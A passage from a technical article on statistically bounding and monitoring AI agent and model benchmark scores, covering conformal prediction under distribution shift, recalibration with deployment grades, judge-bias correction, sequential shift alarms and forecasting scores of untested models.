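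The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. The KL divergence between the agent's two task mixes is 0.83, and with a radius that large, a finite margin requires more than 100,000 calibration tasks. The KL divergence between the error distributions on the two mixes is only about 0.15, which sets the margin at the 497th smallest error. Measuring the same shift by its density ratio, which is 4, lowers the margin to the 489th smallest error.

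### Small changes to many scores

All three distances compare how often each outcome occurs, without regard to how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose every rubric score is a multiple of 0.25, and a new grader subtracts 0.05 from each positive score. The lowered scores are values that no benchmark score had, so the density ratio and the KL divergence are infinite. But no error has changed by more than 0.05, and adding 0.05 to the margin fully restores coverage.

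Transport distances handle this case because they measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Under the ∞-Wasserstein distance, a radius of ε allows every outcome to move by up to ε. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, applied to conformal prediction, has two parameters. First every error may move by up to ε, and then a share ρ of the errors may be replaced by anything at all. The lowest coverage of a margin q is

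F(q − ε) − ρ,

where F(t) is the share of benchmark errors that are at most t. To keep 90% coverage, the evaluator calibrates at 0.9 + ρ and adds ε to the resulting margin. With ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, that means the 476th smallest error plus 0.03. Setting ε to zero gives back the total variation rule, so ρ must again be below 0.1. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same two-part correction to plan safe movements for autonomous systems.

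The evaluator can also set ε as a limit on how far the data shift, then convert it to a limit on how far the errors shift. If f falls by 0.1 for each doubling of human time, and estimates of human time in deployment may be wrong by up to a factor of two, the errors can change by up to 0.1. In general, the largest change in the error is ε times the steepest rate at which the error can change with the data, so a predictor that is sensitive to small changes in its input needs a wider margin.

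A narrower interval is possible if the evaluator knows something about the shift. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) bounds the loss of coverage by a Wasserstein distance and separates the part due to a change in the mix of inputs from the part due to changed outcomes. Its method reweights the data and trains the model to shrink this distance. On six datasets, the method reduced the coverage gap to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case approach. Because some gap remains, coverage may still miss its target. A worst-case interval avoids this as long as its radius is right.

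### The same correction for a fitted band

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the decision whose worst-case result over a set of distributions is best. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that this method and conformal prediction need the same correction under an ∞-Wasserstein shift. Both add the Wasserstein radius to a threshold that already allows for the limited sample.

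An interval predictor model can include the correction in its constraints. The agent's straight band has to contain each score wherever it might move within ε:

minimise h subject to |y_i − a − bx_i| + ε ≤ h for i = 1, …, 500.

The solution is the old band, widened by ε on each side. If task lengths may also shift by up to δ, the left side of each constraint gains a term δ|b|, which favours a flatter line. The program remains convex with three unknowns, so a new benchmark task violates its constraint with average probability at most 3/501. If the task satisfies its constraint, the band also contains its shifted version. The average miss rate in deployment is therefore at most 0.6%, plus ρ if a share ρ of tasks may change completely.

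For a density ratio of up to 4, the evaluator discards fewer tasks instead. Removing the support points in three rounds discards nine tasks and bounds the average miss rate at 12/501 on the benchmark and at four times that, or 9.6%, in deployment. Without a shift, the evaluator could discard 45 tasks.

### Keeping the largest threshold

Sometimes the possible shifts form a short list. A company may know that the agent will run with or without a browser, and with a full or halved step budget. The evaluator can then run the benchmark in all four settings, calibrate a margin in each, and keep the largest. That margin is at least as wide as each setting's own, so coverage is at least 90% in every setting and under any mixture of them. This method needs no distance or radius, but it covers only the settings on the list, and only for tasks like those in the benchmark.

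Doula and Mühlhäuser tested this rule in their audit of inference settings, along with a two-stage alternative for cases where the current setting is unknown. The alternative uses half of the calibration data to set a 95% cutoff for each of the 12 settings. It uses the other half to calibrate a classifier that takes the model's probabilities for a new question and lists the settings that could have produced them. This list has a 95% chance of including the right setting. The method then uses the largest cutoff among the listed settings. The two 5% risks add up to 10%, which gives 90% coverage on average over settings.

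The table shows the average number of answers per set over the eight models, all deployed at 4 bits. "Matched" means calibrated for the setting in use.

| Benchmark | Matched, temperature 0.5 | Largest | Two-stage | Matched, average of four temperatures | Largest | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| DBPedia-14 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
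| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| MobileActions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

At temperature 0.5, using the largest cutoff made the sets only slightly larger and restored average coverage to between 91% and 92% on every benchmark. This is probably because most models require the largest cutoff, or nearly the largest, at that temperature. Using the largest cutoff across all four temperatures made the sets much larger. On CommonsenseQA they contained an average of 3.8 of the five answers, with 97% coverage, because the cutoff for the worst setting also applied in the easier ones.

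The two-stage method overcovered even at temperature 0.5, where coverage for individual models ranged from 94% to 100% against the 90% target. If the classifier lists the right setting, the cutoff is set for 95% coverage, and any other setting on the list can only raise the cutoff. For Qwen2.5-3B on CommonsenseQA, the average set contained almost all five answers, compared with 1.5 under matched calibration. The method did better than the largest cutoff on DBPedia-14 and MobileActions when the temperature varied, presumably because it could rule out the worst settings often enough to make up for its stricter level.

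Pooling the data from all 12 settings guarantees coverage only on average over the same mixture of settings, so coverage can fall short in an individual setting. At 4 bits and temperature 0.5, coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 69%.

### Where the radius comes from

When the possible shifts can't be listed, someone has to choose the largest shift size the interval should cover. One way is to look at past gaps between a benchmark and later data. Cauchois and colleagues measured such gaps using new test sets that other researchers had collected for two image benchmarks by closely following the original procedures. Ordinary conformal sets contained the correct label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%.

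By the formulas above, such a drop, say from 90% to 80%, requires a radius of at least 2 in density ratio, 0.1 in total variation distance, or 0.044 in KL divergence. So even a careful attempt to repeat a benchmark can produce a shift that uses up the whole total variation allowance. Changing the model's settings can produce a much larger shift. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's audit, the worst fall on MMLU-Pro, from 90% to 51%, implies a KL divergence of at least 0.5. A radius based on past gaps is therefore useful only if the next change is of a similar kind.

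Evaluators without a record of past gaps can use differences within the benchmark to choose the radius. Cauchois and colleagues argue that future data may well shift as much as existing data vary, and choose the radius so that coverage holds in every sufficiently large region of the data. For the agent, an evaluator might require 90% coverage in every range of human time that contains at least 20% of tasks. Long tasks are the worst such range and need a margin of about 0.32. That margin covers 98% of the whole benchmark, which corresponds to a density ratio of 5 or a KL radius of 0.084. The interval also keeps 90% coverage under other shifts within that radius, including changes in scoring.

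With many features, there are too many regions to check, so Cauchois and colleagues draw random directions in feature space, find the worst-covered slice along each, and widen the sets until coverage is adequate in most directions. A faster version uses regression to find the direction in which errors grow most. On the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and on an extended set of handwritten digits, each way of setting the radius gave higher coverage than ordinary conformal sets, and the sets were not much larger.

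They also tested a fixed radius on nine regression datasets, which they reweighted along the main direction of variation. The radius was 0.01 in chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. On five datasets, average coverage stayed above the 95% target even though the actual divergence exceeded the radius, ranging from 0.02 to 3.65. These shifts were evidently not the worst possible for their size. Exceeding the radius is therefore a poor predictor of coverage failure, although coverage is guaranteed for shifts within it.

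The last source is judgement, which is easier to apply to some distances than to others. A contracts manager can say whether any kind of work might become more than four times as common, or what share of requests might be of an entirely new type, but few people could say whether a KL divergence will stay below 0.05.

### An assumption moved or removed

Critics can object that a radius only replaces one assumption with another. Instead of assuming that deployment matches the benchmark, the evaluator assumes that it lies within 0.05 of it. The evaluator cannot confirm either assumption from benchmark scores, or detect a change in scoring from unscored deployment tasks. Cauchois and colleagues call their own method for choosing the radius heuristic, and say that the most glaring open question is what level of robustness is right.

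Guarding against every shift up to a given size can also make decisions more cautious than the actual shift requires. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, give an example in which a planner observes a signal z and must choose an action between −1 and 1 before learning its cost per unit, which is z plus noise. The planner should choose −1 if z is clearly positive and 1 if it is clearly negative, while 0 is the cautious choice. In deployment the average signal rises by s. A planner who knows that only the signal has shifted becomes more decisive as s grows, because the sign of the cost becomes clearer, but one who guards against every shift of that size in signal and cost becomes more cautious. If signal and noise both have a standard deviation of 1 and both planners want 80% confidence, each chooses 0 about 60% of the time without a shift. At s = 2, this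 falls to about 12% for the first planner and rises above 95% for the second.

The objection is correct about what the data can show, but a stated radius is still better than an unstated assumption of no shift, because other people can contest it. The calculation also works in reverse, giving the largest shift that a given interval covers, as the next table shows for four margins. The widths again assume errors spread evenly within each group, and each of the last three columns gives the largest shift at which average coverage is still at least 90%.

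| Error used as margin | Width on either side | Density ratio | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451st | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 476th | 0.27 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.02 |
| 489th | 0.31 | 4 | 0.076 | 0.07 |
| 500th | 0.35 | 50 | 0.098 | 0.30 |

In this example, robustness does not widen the interval much because even the largest errors are moderate. If a few browser crashes had produced errors of 0.9, the 500th error would give an interval that covers nearly the whole scale, and the evaluator would have to accept a smaller radius.

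The table shows that the 489th error is not enough if long tasks become five times as common. The first row is the ordinary 90% interval, whose claim can fail if the kinds of task it misses become any more common.

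## Using scores collected in deployment

Once the agent is deployed, the evaluator can grade some of its tasks and measure the errors directly. If those tasks are exchangeable with the ones still to come, split conformal prediction applies to them as it did to the benchmark. The evaluator then needs neither density ratios nor a radius. Differences from the benchmark, such as a stricter grader or a missing browser, don't weaken the guarantee, because they already affect the graded tasks' scores.

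### Recalibrating on a few dozen tasks

With 50 graded tasks and α = 0.1, the margin is the 46th smallest error. Under the error distributions assumed earlier for the agent, this will be about 0.31, the same as the reweighted margin. The evaluator can compute it without knowing that long tasks have become more common.

A small sample makes the coverage of any one interval less certain:

| Graded tasks | Margin | Standard deviation of true coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 80% |
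|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest error | 9.0 points | 13% |
| 20 | 19th smallest | 6.3 points | 7% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 4.1 points | 2% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 2.1 points | under 0.1% |

A finite margin requires at least nine tasks. An evaluator with 50 tasks who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% should use the 49th smallest error instead of the 46th.

Adding the 50 new errors to the 500 old ones would make the benchmark errors dominate the ranking. The pooled margin for the agent is about 0.254, which covers only 76% of deployment tasks. The benchmark scores are more useful for refitting f, or for estimating how the typical error grows with task length, while the deployment sample sets the margin.

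Separate margins for short and long tasks need at least nine graded tasks of each kind. If 20% of deployment tasks are short, a random sample of 50 contains fewer than nine short ones about 31% of the time. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing a fixed number of each kind.

### Choosing which tasks to grade

The safest procedure is to draw tasks at random from the request log before anyone looks at the agent's work. The evaluator may sample some kinds of task more heavily than others, as long as the weights used in ranking the scores correct for the uneven sampling. These weights are exact because the evaluator chose the sampling rates.

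Late grades can bias a random sample. Suppose experts grade short tasks within a day but need two weeks for long ones. After a week, every graded task is short, and a margin calibrated on them covers about 71% of deployment tasks. The evaluator can wait until the whole batch is graded or treat each missing error as infinite. If 3 of the 50 grades are missing, the second option makes the 46th smallest error the second largest of the 47 known ones, and the guarantee holds whatever the missing scores are. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats the new task's error as infinite in the same way.

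Selective grading is a bigger problem when a task's score affects whether it gets graded. Suppose clients return grades for 90% of the tasks the interval covers but only 30% of those it misses, because they throw poor work away. If true coverage is 75%, coverage among the graded tasks is 0.675/0.75, or 90%, so the graded tasks give no sign of the problem. Weights based on task length cannot correct this. The evaluator has to collect the missing grades, or count them as infinite errors and accept a wider interval.

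### Correcting automatic grades with human ones

A language-model judge can grade every task cheaply, but its average grade may be biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that such judges tend to give similar grades and avoid the extremes of the scale. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human grades to remove this bias from the estimated average score.

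Suppose experts grade n tasks drawn at random and a judge grades those tasks and N others. Let ȳ be the average human grade, and let ḡ₁ and ḡ₂ be the judge's averages on the n tasks and on the N others. In the version by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, the estimate is

μ̂ = ȳ + λ(ḡ₂ − ḡ₁),

where λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. For example, if ȳ = 0.46, ḡ₁ = 0.60, ḡ₂ = 0.57 and λ = 1, the estimate is 0.43. The judge is lenient by about 0.14, but that cancels in the difference. What remains is evidence that the 50 tasks the experts happened to grade were slightly easier than the rest.

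The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, however bad the judge is, because ḡ₁ and ḡ₂ have the same expected value. This requires the two sets of tasks to come from the same distribution. Human grades from the benchmark therefore cannot correct the judge's grades in deployment, where the judge's bias may be different.

If ρ is the correlation between human and automatic grades, the best choice of λ is

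λ* = Cov(y, g) / [(1 + n/N) Var(g)],

and it multiplies the variance of the human-only average by

1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N).

With n = 50, N = 2,000 and ρ = 0.7, the variance falls by 48%, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 96 human grades alone. If human grades have a standard deviation of 0.3, the usual 95% margin of error shrinks from 0.083 to 0.060. With the best λ, any correlation reduces the variance, even a negative one. With λ fixed at 1 and equal variance in the human and judge grades, using the judge reduces the variance only if ρ exceeds about 0.51.

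The usual interval around μ̂ relies on the central limit theorem, so it isn't distribution-free. Hoeffding's inequality is, but it would give a wider interval than the human grades alone. The difference y − g can run from −1 to 1, twice the range of y, so the margin for that part alone is double the one from human grades. A narrower distribution-free interval requires a bound that uses the observed variance.

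In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six sets of machine translations. They repeatedly drew between 20 and 200 examples with human scores and 800 with automatic scores only, and estimated the difference in quality between two systems. With a language-model metric called GEMBA, nominal 95% intervals from automatic scores alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. The share of human scoring that a metric saves is roughly the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences.

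Judge scores need the correction even when the judge agrees closely with humans. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many numeric measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". This is probably because an accurate judge adds little noise, so even a small bias in favour of one system can become statistically significant once there are enough scores.

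Arawjo advises using a judge if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. The accompanying software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels. Small samples are a problem because the evaluator also has to estimate λ. In simulations with heavy-tailed data, Gao and colleagues found that the standard corrected test gave too many false positives when few examples had human scores. A permutation test did better, but it assumes that the score differences are symmetric.

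### Adjusting the interval after every task

Recalibration on a single sample assumes that deployment then stays as it was. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this assumption by changing the miscoverage level after each task. If miss(t) is 1 when the interval misses the t-th score and 0 when it covers it, the next level is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

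The margin for the next task is the error whose rank gives coverage 1 − α(t+1). With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.05, a miss lowers the level α(t) by 0.045, which widens the interval. A covered score raises the level by 0.005, so nine covered scores offset one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. If the level falls below 0, the interval becomes the whole scale, so it cannot miss and the level rises again. If the level exceeds 1, the interval is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After T tasks it has moved by γ × (Tα − number of misses), which gives

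|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ).

For γ = 0.05, T = 1,000 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 0.95/50, or 1.9 percentage points, so the interval will miss between 81 and 119 of the 1,000 scores. The argument does not use probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of scores, even one that an adversary chooses.

However, this guarantee concerns only the average over time. If the agent handles 100 tasks a week, intervals that miss 40 scores in the first week and none in the next three have missed 10% overall. The wide intervals in later weeks don't help a client whose work arrived in the first week. A rule that reports the whole scale nine times and an empty interval the tenth time can also satisfy the guarantee, even though it is useless. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore classes this as a weaker guarantee than ordinary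 conformal coverage.

A large step size γ makes the interval unstable, while a small one makes it slow to adapt. Suppose the evaluator keeps ranking the 500 benchmark errors and lets only the level change. To cover 90% of the agent's deployment tasks, the level has to settle near 0.025. With γ = 0.05, a single miss at that level lowers it to −0.02, and the next four tasks get an interval that covers the whole scale. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the interval changes smoothly but takes well over 100 tasks to approach the right width. The bound is then 18 points for 1,000 tasks and takes about 9,000 tasks to fall to 2 points.

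Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and plotted four for which a fixed level had clearly failed. With the adaptive level, coverage over any two-year window varied no more than it would if misses were independent events with a 10% chance. A fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Stock prices are a convenient case because the true value becomes available every day without extra work. If experts grade only 50 of the agent's tasks each week, the evaluator can update only on those, so 1,000 updates take 20 weeks.

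### Fifty agents scored every hour

Yuxuan Gao, Megan Wang and Yi Ling Yu used the adaptive method in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*. Their system, AgentPulse, computes a score for each of 50 agents every hour and forecasts it up to 72 hours ahead. The score has four parts:

| Part | Weight | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 35% | Average of five benchmarks, with 0.5 for a missing result |
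| Adoption | 25% | GitHub stars, package downloads, editor installs |
| Sentiment | 20% | Tone of posts on nine platforms |
| Ecosystem | 20% | Contributors, share of issues closed, recency of releases |

An interval for this composite is a forecast of an agent's standing, 65% of which is based on factors other than task performance. A user could not rely on it to predict how well the agent will do on the next contract.

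After a new version of the coding agent Windsurf came out, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and narrowed again over the next 48 hours. The fixed-width intervals lost coverage. In quiet periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than ordinary conformal ones. The 35% figure comes from a single plotted release, so it may not be typical.

Gao, Wang and Yu also calibrated separately for 15 "volatile" agents, whose sentiment differed most between platforms. Average coverage for this group rose from 64.6% to 80.4%, against a target of 80%, and its intervals became 22% wider. The size of the gain is uncertain because the reported figures are inconsistent. If the 15 volatile agents averaged 64.6% and the other 35 averaged 80%, as reported, the overall average before separate calibration would be about 75%, but the reported figure is 80.4%. An improvement is plausible, as with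 the agent's short and long tasks.

Hourly histories are unlikely to be exchangeable. Two 24-hour forecasts made an hour apart cover 23 of the same hours, so their errors are nearly the same. A month of hourly scores contains 720 errors but only 30 separate days. Reordering the errors would also break up the runs of large ones that follow a release, and Gao, Wang and Yu report drops in coverage at weekends and holidays. Ordinary conformal intervals worked over the period studied, with average coverage between 79% and 83%, but the theorem does not guarantee this for the next month. The adaptive method's long-run bound does apply to such data. The study says it needs "bounded shift", but Gibbs and Candès's proof does not require this.

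### Looking often without raising false alarms

An evaluator who receives weekly grades will want to check each week whether the interval still works. Ordinary tests are unsuitable for this. If each weekly test uses new data and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

An evaluator can use a bet as a test that stays valid however often they check it. Suppose the user will tolerate a miss rate of up to 15%, five points above the target. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 5/3 after each miss and by 15/17 after each covered score. At a miss rate of 15%, the expected multiplier is 0.15 × 5/3 + 0.85 × 15/17 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average unless the miss rate is too high. If the miss rate stays at or below 15%, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c, by Ville's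 inequality. Raising the alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore keeps the lifetime chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

If the agent's interval misses 25% of deployment tasks, the stake reaches 20 after a little under 100 graded tasks on average. But at a miss rate of 18%, the stake tends to shrink under this bet, and the alarm may never go off. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that coverage is adequate. Spreading the stake over several bets helps detect smaller coverage problems, though these always take longer to detect than large ones. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected detection delay varies inversely with how much the shift raises the average loss.

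Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a general test on this principle. They compute an upper bound on the average loss before deployment and a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The loss can be anything with a limited range, including whether an interval missed the true value. The test still works if grades arrive late or in batches, and if the distribution keeps drifting.

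Because the test tracks losses, it doesn't raise an alarm for harmless shifts. In an experiment with prediction sets for images, Podkopaev and Ramdas treated a five-point drop in coverage as harmful and added fog to the images at three levels of severity. Only the heaviest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

When the distribution drifts, the test tracks the average loss since launch, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. If the agent's interval misses 10% of the first 1,000 graded tasks and 25% from then on, the overall miss rate reaches 15% only after another 500 tasks. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a new test at every time point and reacting to whichever alarm comes first. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, but if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the expected time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps.

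Conformal test martingales are betting strategies based on ranks instead of losses. For each new task, the evaluator computes a p-value, the share of errors so far that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When errors grow, small p-values become more common, and a bet on them gains. However, any departure from exchangeability can trigger the alarm, even a shift that makes the agent's work easier to predict.

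Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, address this by weighting the ranks with estimated density ratios, so that the martingale adapts to a change in the mix of tasks. A second martingale looks only at the inputs. Together they suggest a cause:

| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale on errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A change in the mix that weighting can handle |
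| Alarm | Alarm | A change in the mix too extreme for weighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | A change in the scores on a given kind of task |

On medical spending data with a harmless shift, coverage stayed above its 90% target, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while the weighted one did not. When the scores for given inputs changed, the weighted martingale raised the alarm after an average of 116 to 190 data points on three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. The ordinary martingale was just as fast as the weighted one, so the speed comes from ranking errors by size instead of only recording whether the interval missed. The weighted version's advantage is that it avoids needless alarms. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their general theorem, which requires each new data point to be independent of the order of earlier ones, given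 their values. They state that the correction does not affect their practical method or experiments.

Automatic labels can slightly shorten the delay before an alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with prediction-powered inference. They monitored a small language model answering questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. The model's average loss passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone, and at about step 500 with automatic labels from another model. With GPT-4.1, a stronger labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450 on average.

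### After an alarm

An alarm means the current interval is no longer safe to use, so the user should use a wider one or check the work by hand until there is a new margin. Meanwhile, the evaluator can compare the agent's version, tools, sampling settings and grader with the recorded ones, which requires no new grades. If none of these has changed, the next step is to compare errors within each kind of task, as in the one-off check. If a new mix of tasks explains the alarm, new weights or separate margins are enough. Otherwise, the evaluator needs new grades.

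Those grades should come from tasks completed after the alarm. The tasks that triggered it are a biased sample, because alarms tend to follow a run of unusually large errors, and some of those tasks predate the change. At 50 graded tasks a week, collecting nine new errors takes a day or two, and a full week provides enough for the 50-task margin. If the developer responds by updating the agent, collection has to start again.

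## Bounding the scores of models not yet tested

If the developer replaces the model inside the agent, the deployment scores collected so far are for the old model. Until the new model has run some tasks, any interval for its score has to be based on data from other models. Each data point is then a model instead of a task. The target y is the model's average score on one benchmark, and x is something the evaluator knows in advance, usually the amount of computation used to train the model or its scores on other benchmarks.

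*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gives a simple example. It fits a straight line to 34 models to predict their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from their scores on SWE-bench Verified:

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4.

The 95% prediction interval is ±16.2 points. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, it runs from 71% to 104%. The interval extends past 100%, an impossible score, because the margin is set at about twice the typical error of 8.2 points, which assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Setting the margin from the ranked errors would remove that assumption, but the next model would still have to be exchangeable with the 34 models.

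### Why successive models are not exchangeable

Many models are fine-tuned from the same base model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored thousands of models that anyone can download. In the first quarter of 2025, 1,115 of these models descended from 17 base models, and 197 of them from Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning adds little computation, so the study gives all 197 the same x, and their scores tend to be similar. Scores of models from one developer can also deviate from the regression line in the same direction. In the GPQA regression, Google's models were on average 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's 6.9 points below it. A correction for each developer might not work for later models, because Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 2.9 points above the line.

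Developers also choose which results to publish. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* notes that most scores for leading models come from the developers themselves, and that independent checks follow weeks to months later. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Even after they dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, they had scores for only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. If developers withhold the lowest third of their results, an interval that covers 90% of the published scores might miss every withheld one and so cover as few as 60% of all results.

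The third problem is that models improve over time. If the next model were exchangeable with 19 earlier ones, it would beat them all with probability 1/20, and the highest past score would be a valid 95% upper limit. But developers usually release a flagship model because it beats its predecessors, so its score exceeds this limit most of the time. Subtracting a trend from the scores helps only if the errors around the trend are exchangeable and the trend continues.

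The limit fails by definition for the frontier model, the most capable one at its release. Even if models are exchangeable, an evaluator who asks only about record-breaking models selects the one case in 20 that the limit misses. Reweighting cannot help, because no earlier model scored as high, so the density ratio is infinite.

### Predicting a model better than any seen before

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. In their problem, the evaluator can run the new model on 50 questions and use other models' full results to estimate its accuracy on the whole benchmark. This is easier than predicting the score of a model that hasn't been tested at all.

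They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one test, they split the models at random into known and new. In the other, the known models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Random split, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
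|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT (based on the theory of school tests) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW (predictions corrected with real results) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regressions learn how a weak model's answers to a few questions relate to its total score. Strong models can correctly answer questions that all the weak ones got wrong, and the regressions have no data on what that implies for the total. The regressions also penalise large coefficients, which probably pulls their predictions towards the weak models' average score. Quadrupling the number of questions hardly reduces their error.

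AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) is related to prediction-powered inference but uses earlier models' results on each question in place of a judge's grades. On the stronger models, its advantage over the simple average was 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200. Increasing the number of random questions from 50 to 100 helped more on these models than using AIPW did, cutting the simple average's error from 4.6 to 3.1 points.

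Almost every method except the simple average had larger errors when the new model's pattern of right and wrong answers differed more from those of the known models. An evaluator with any access to a new model should therefore test it on a random sample of the benchmark's questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average score on 200 random questions is within 9.6 points of the full benchmark score with 95% confidence, however much the new model differs from the known ones.

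### A ceiling for each level of training compute

Without access to the model, an evaluator may know only how much computation the developer plans to use. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated how high scores reach at each level of compute. With z as the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in training, they fitted the curve

q(z) = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + bz))), with b ≥ 0,

which rises from y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. They used quantile regression for the 98th percentile, so a score above the curve costs 49 times as much per point as a score below it. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

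The 98th percentile was chosen instead of the highest score because the highest score depends on how many models people happen to train and on unusual models. For example, one derivative of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the MATH problems, while the next best derivative scored 8%.

To test the curves, Zhang, Jin and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four consecutive periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to the models in each of the first three periods and checked it against the models in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, newer models exceeded the curve more often than intended, and on IFEval they did so mainly in the earliest comparison.

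A 2-point coverage error is large when the target is 98%. If coverage falls from 98% to 96%, the share of models above the curve doubles from 2% to 4%. A 2-point tolerance also accepts any coverage above 98%, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. An upper bound of 100% on every score would cover every model, so its coverage error would be exactly 2 points on every benchmark. The curves' average error over all six benchmarks was slightly larger, at 2.2 points.

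Coverage alone therefore doesn't show that the curves are useful. The penalty that the regression minimises is better evidence, because it also grows when the curve lies far above the scores. In the later periods, the penalty averaged 0.0049 for the curves and 0.0062 for a constant limit that ignores compute. If scores average 50%, the trivial limit of 100% would have a penalty of 0.01.

The tests also left out every model whose compute fell outside the range of the earlier period, including any trained with more compute than all earlier models, as frontier models usually are. The data may not determine the curve above that range. For example, a sigmoid that levels off at 50% and one that levels off at 100% can stay within 1.5 points of each other until the higher one reaches 12%.

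Some evidence suggests that the curves hold for longer than a quarter. Zhang, Jin and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, and the leaderboard curves remained above nearly all the best scores, again except on MATH. A separate fit by model size shows larger changes over the whole period of the data. The 98th percentile for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which was one of the four stable benchmarks. Part of that rise may come from longer training, which uses more compute for the same model size.

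### Filling in a table of scores

Developers usually publish some scores on release day, and an evaluator can use them to predict the missing ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a tool for this called BenchPress. It converts percentage scores to logits, ln(y/(1 − y)), rescales each benchmark, and approximates the result for model m on benchmark b as

μ + a_m + c_b + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2.

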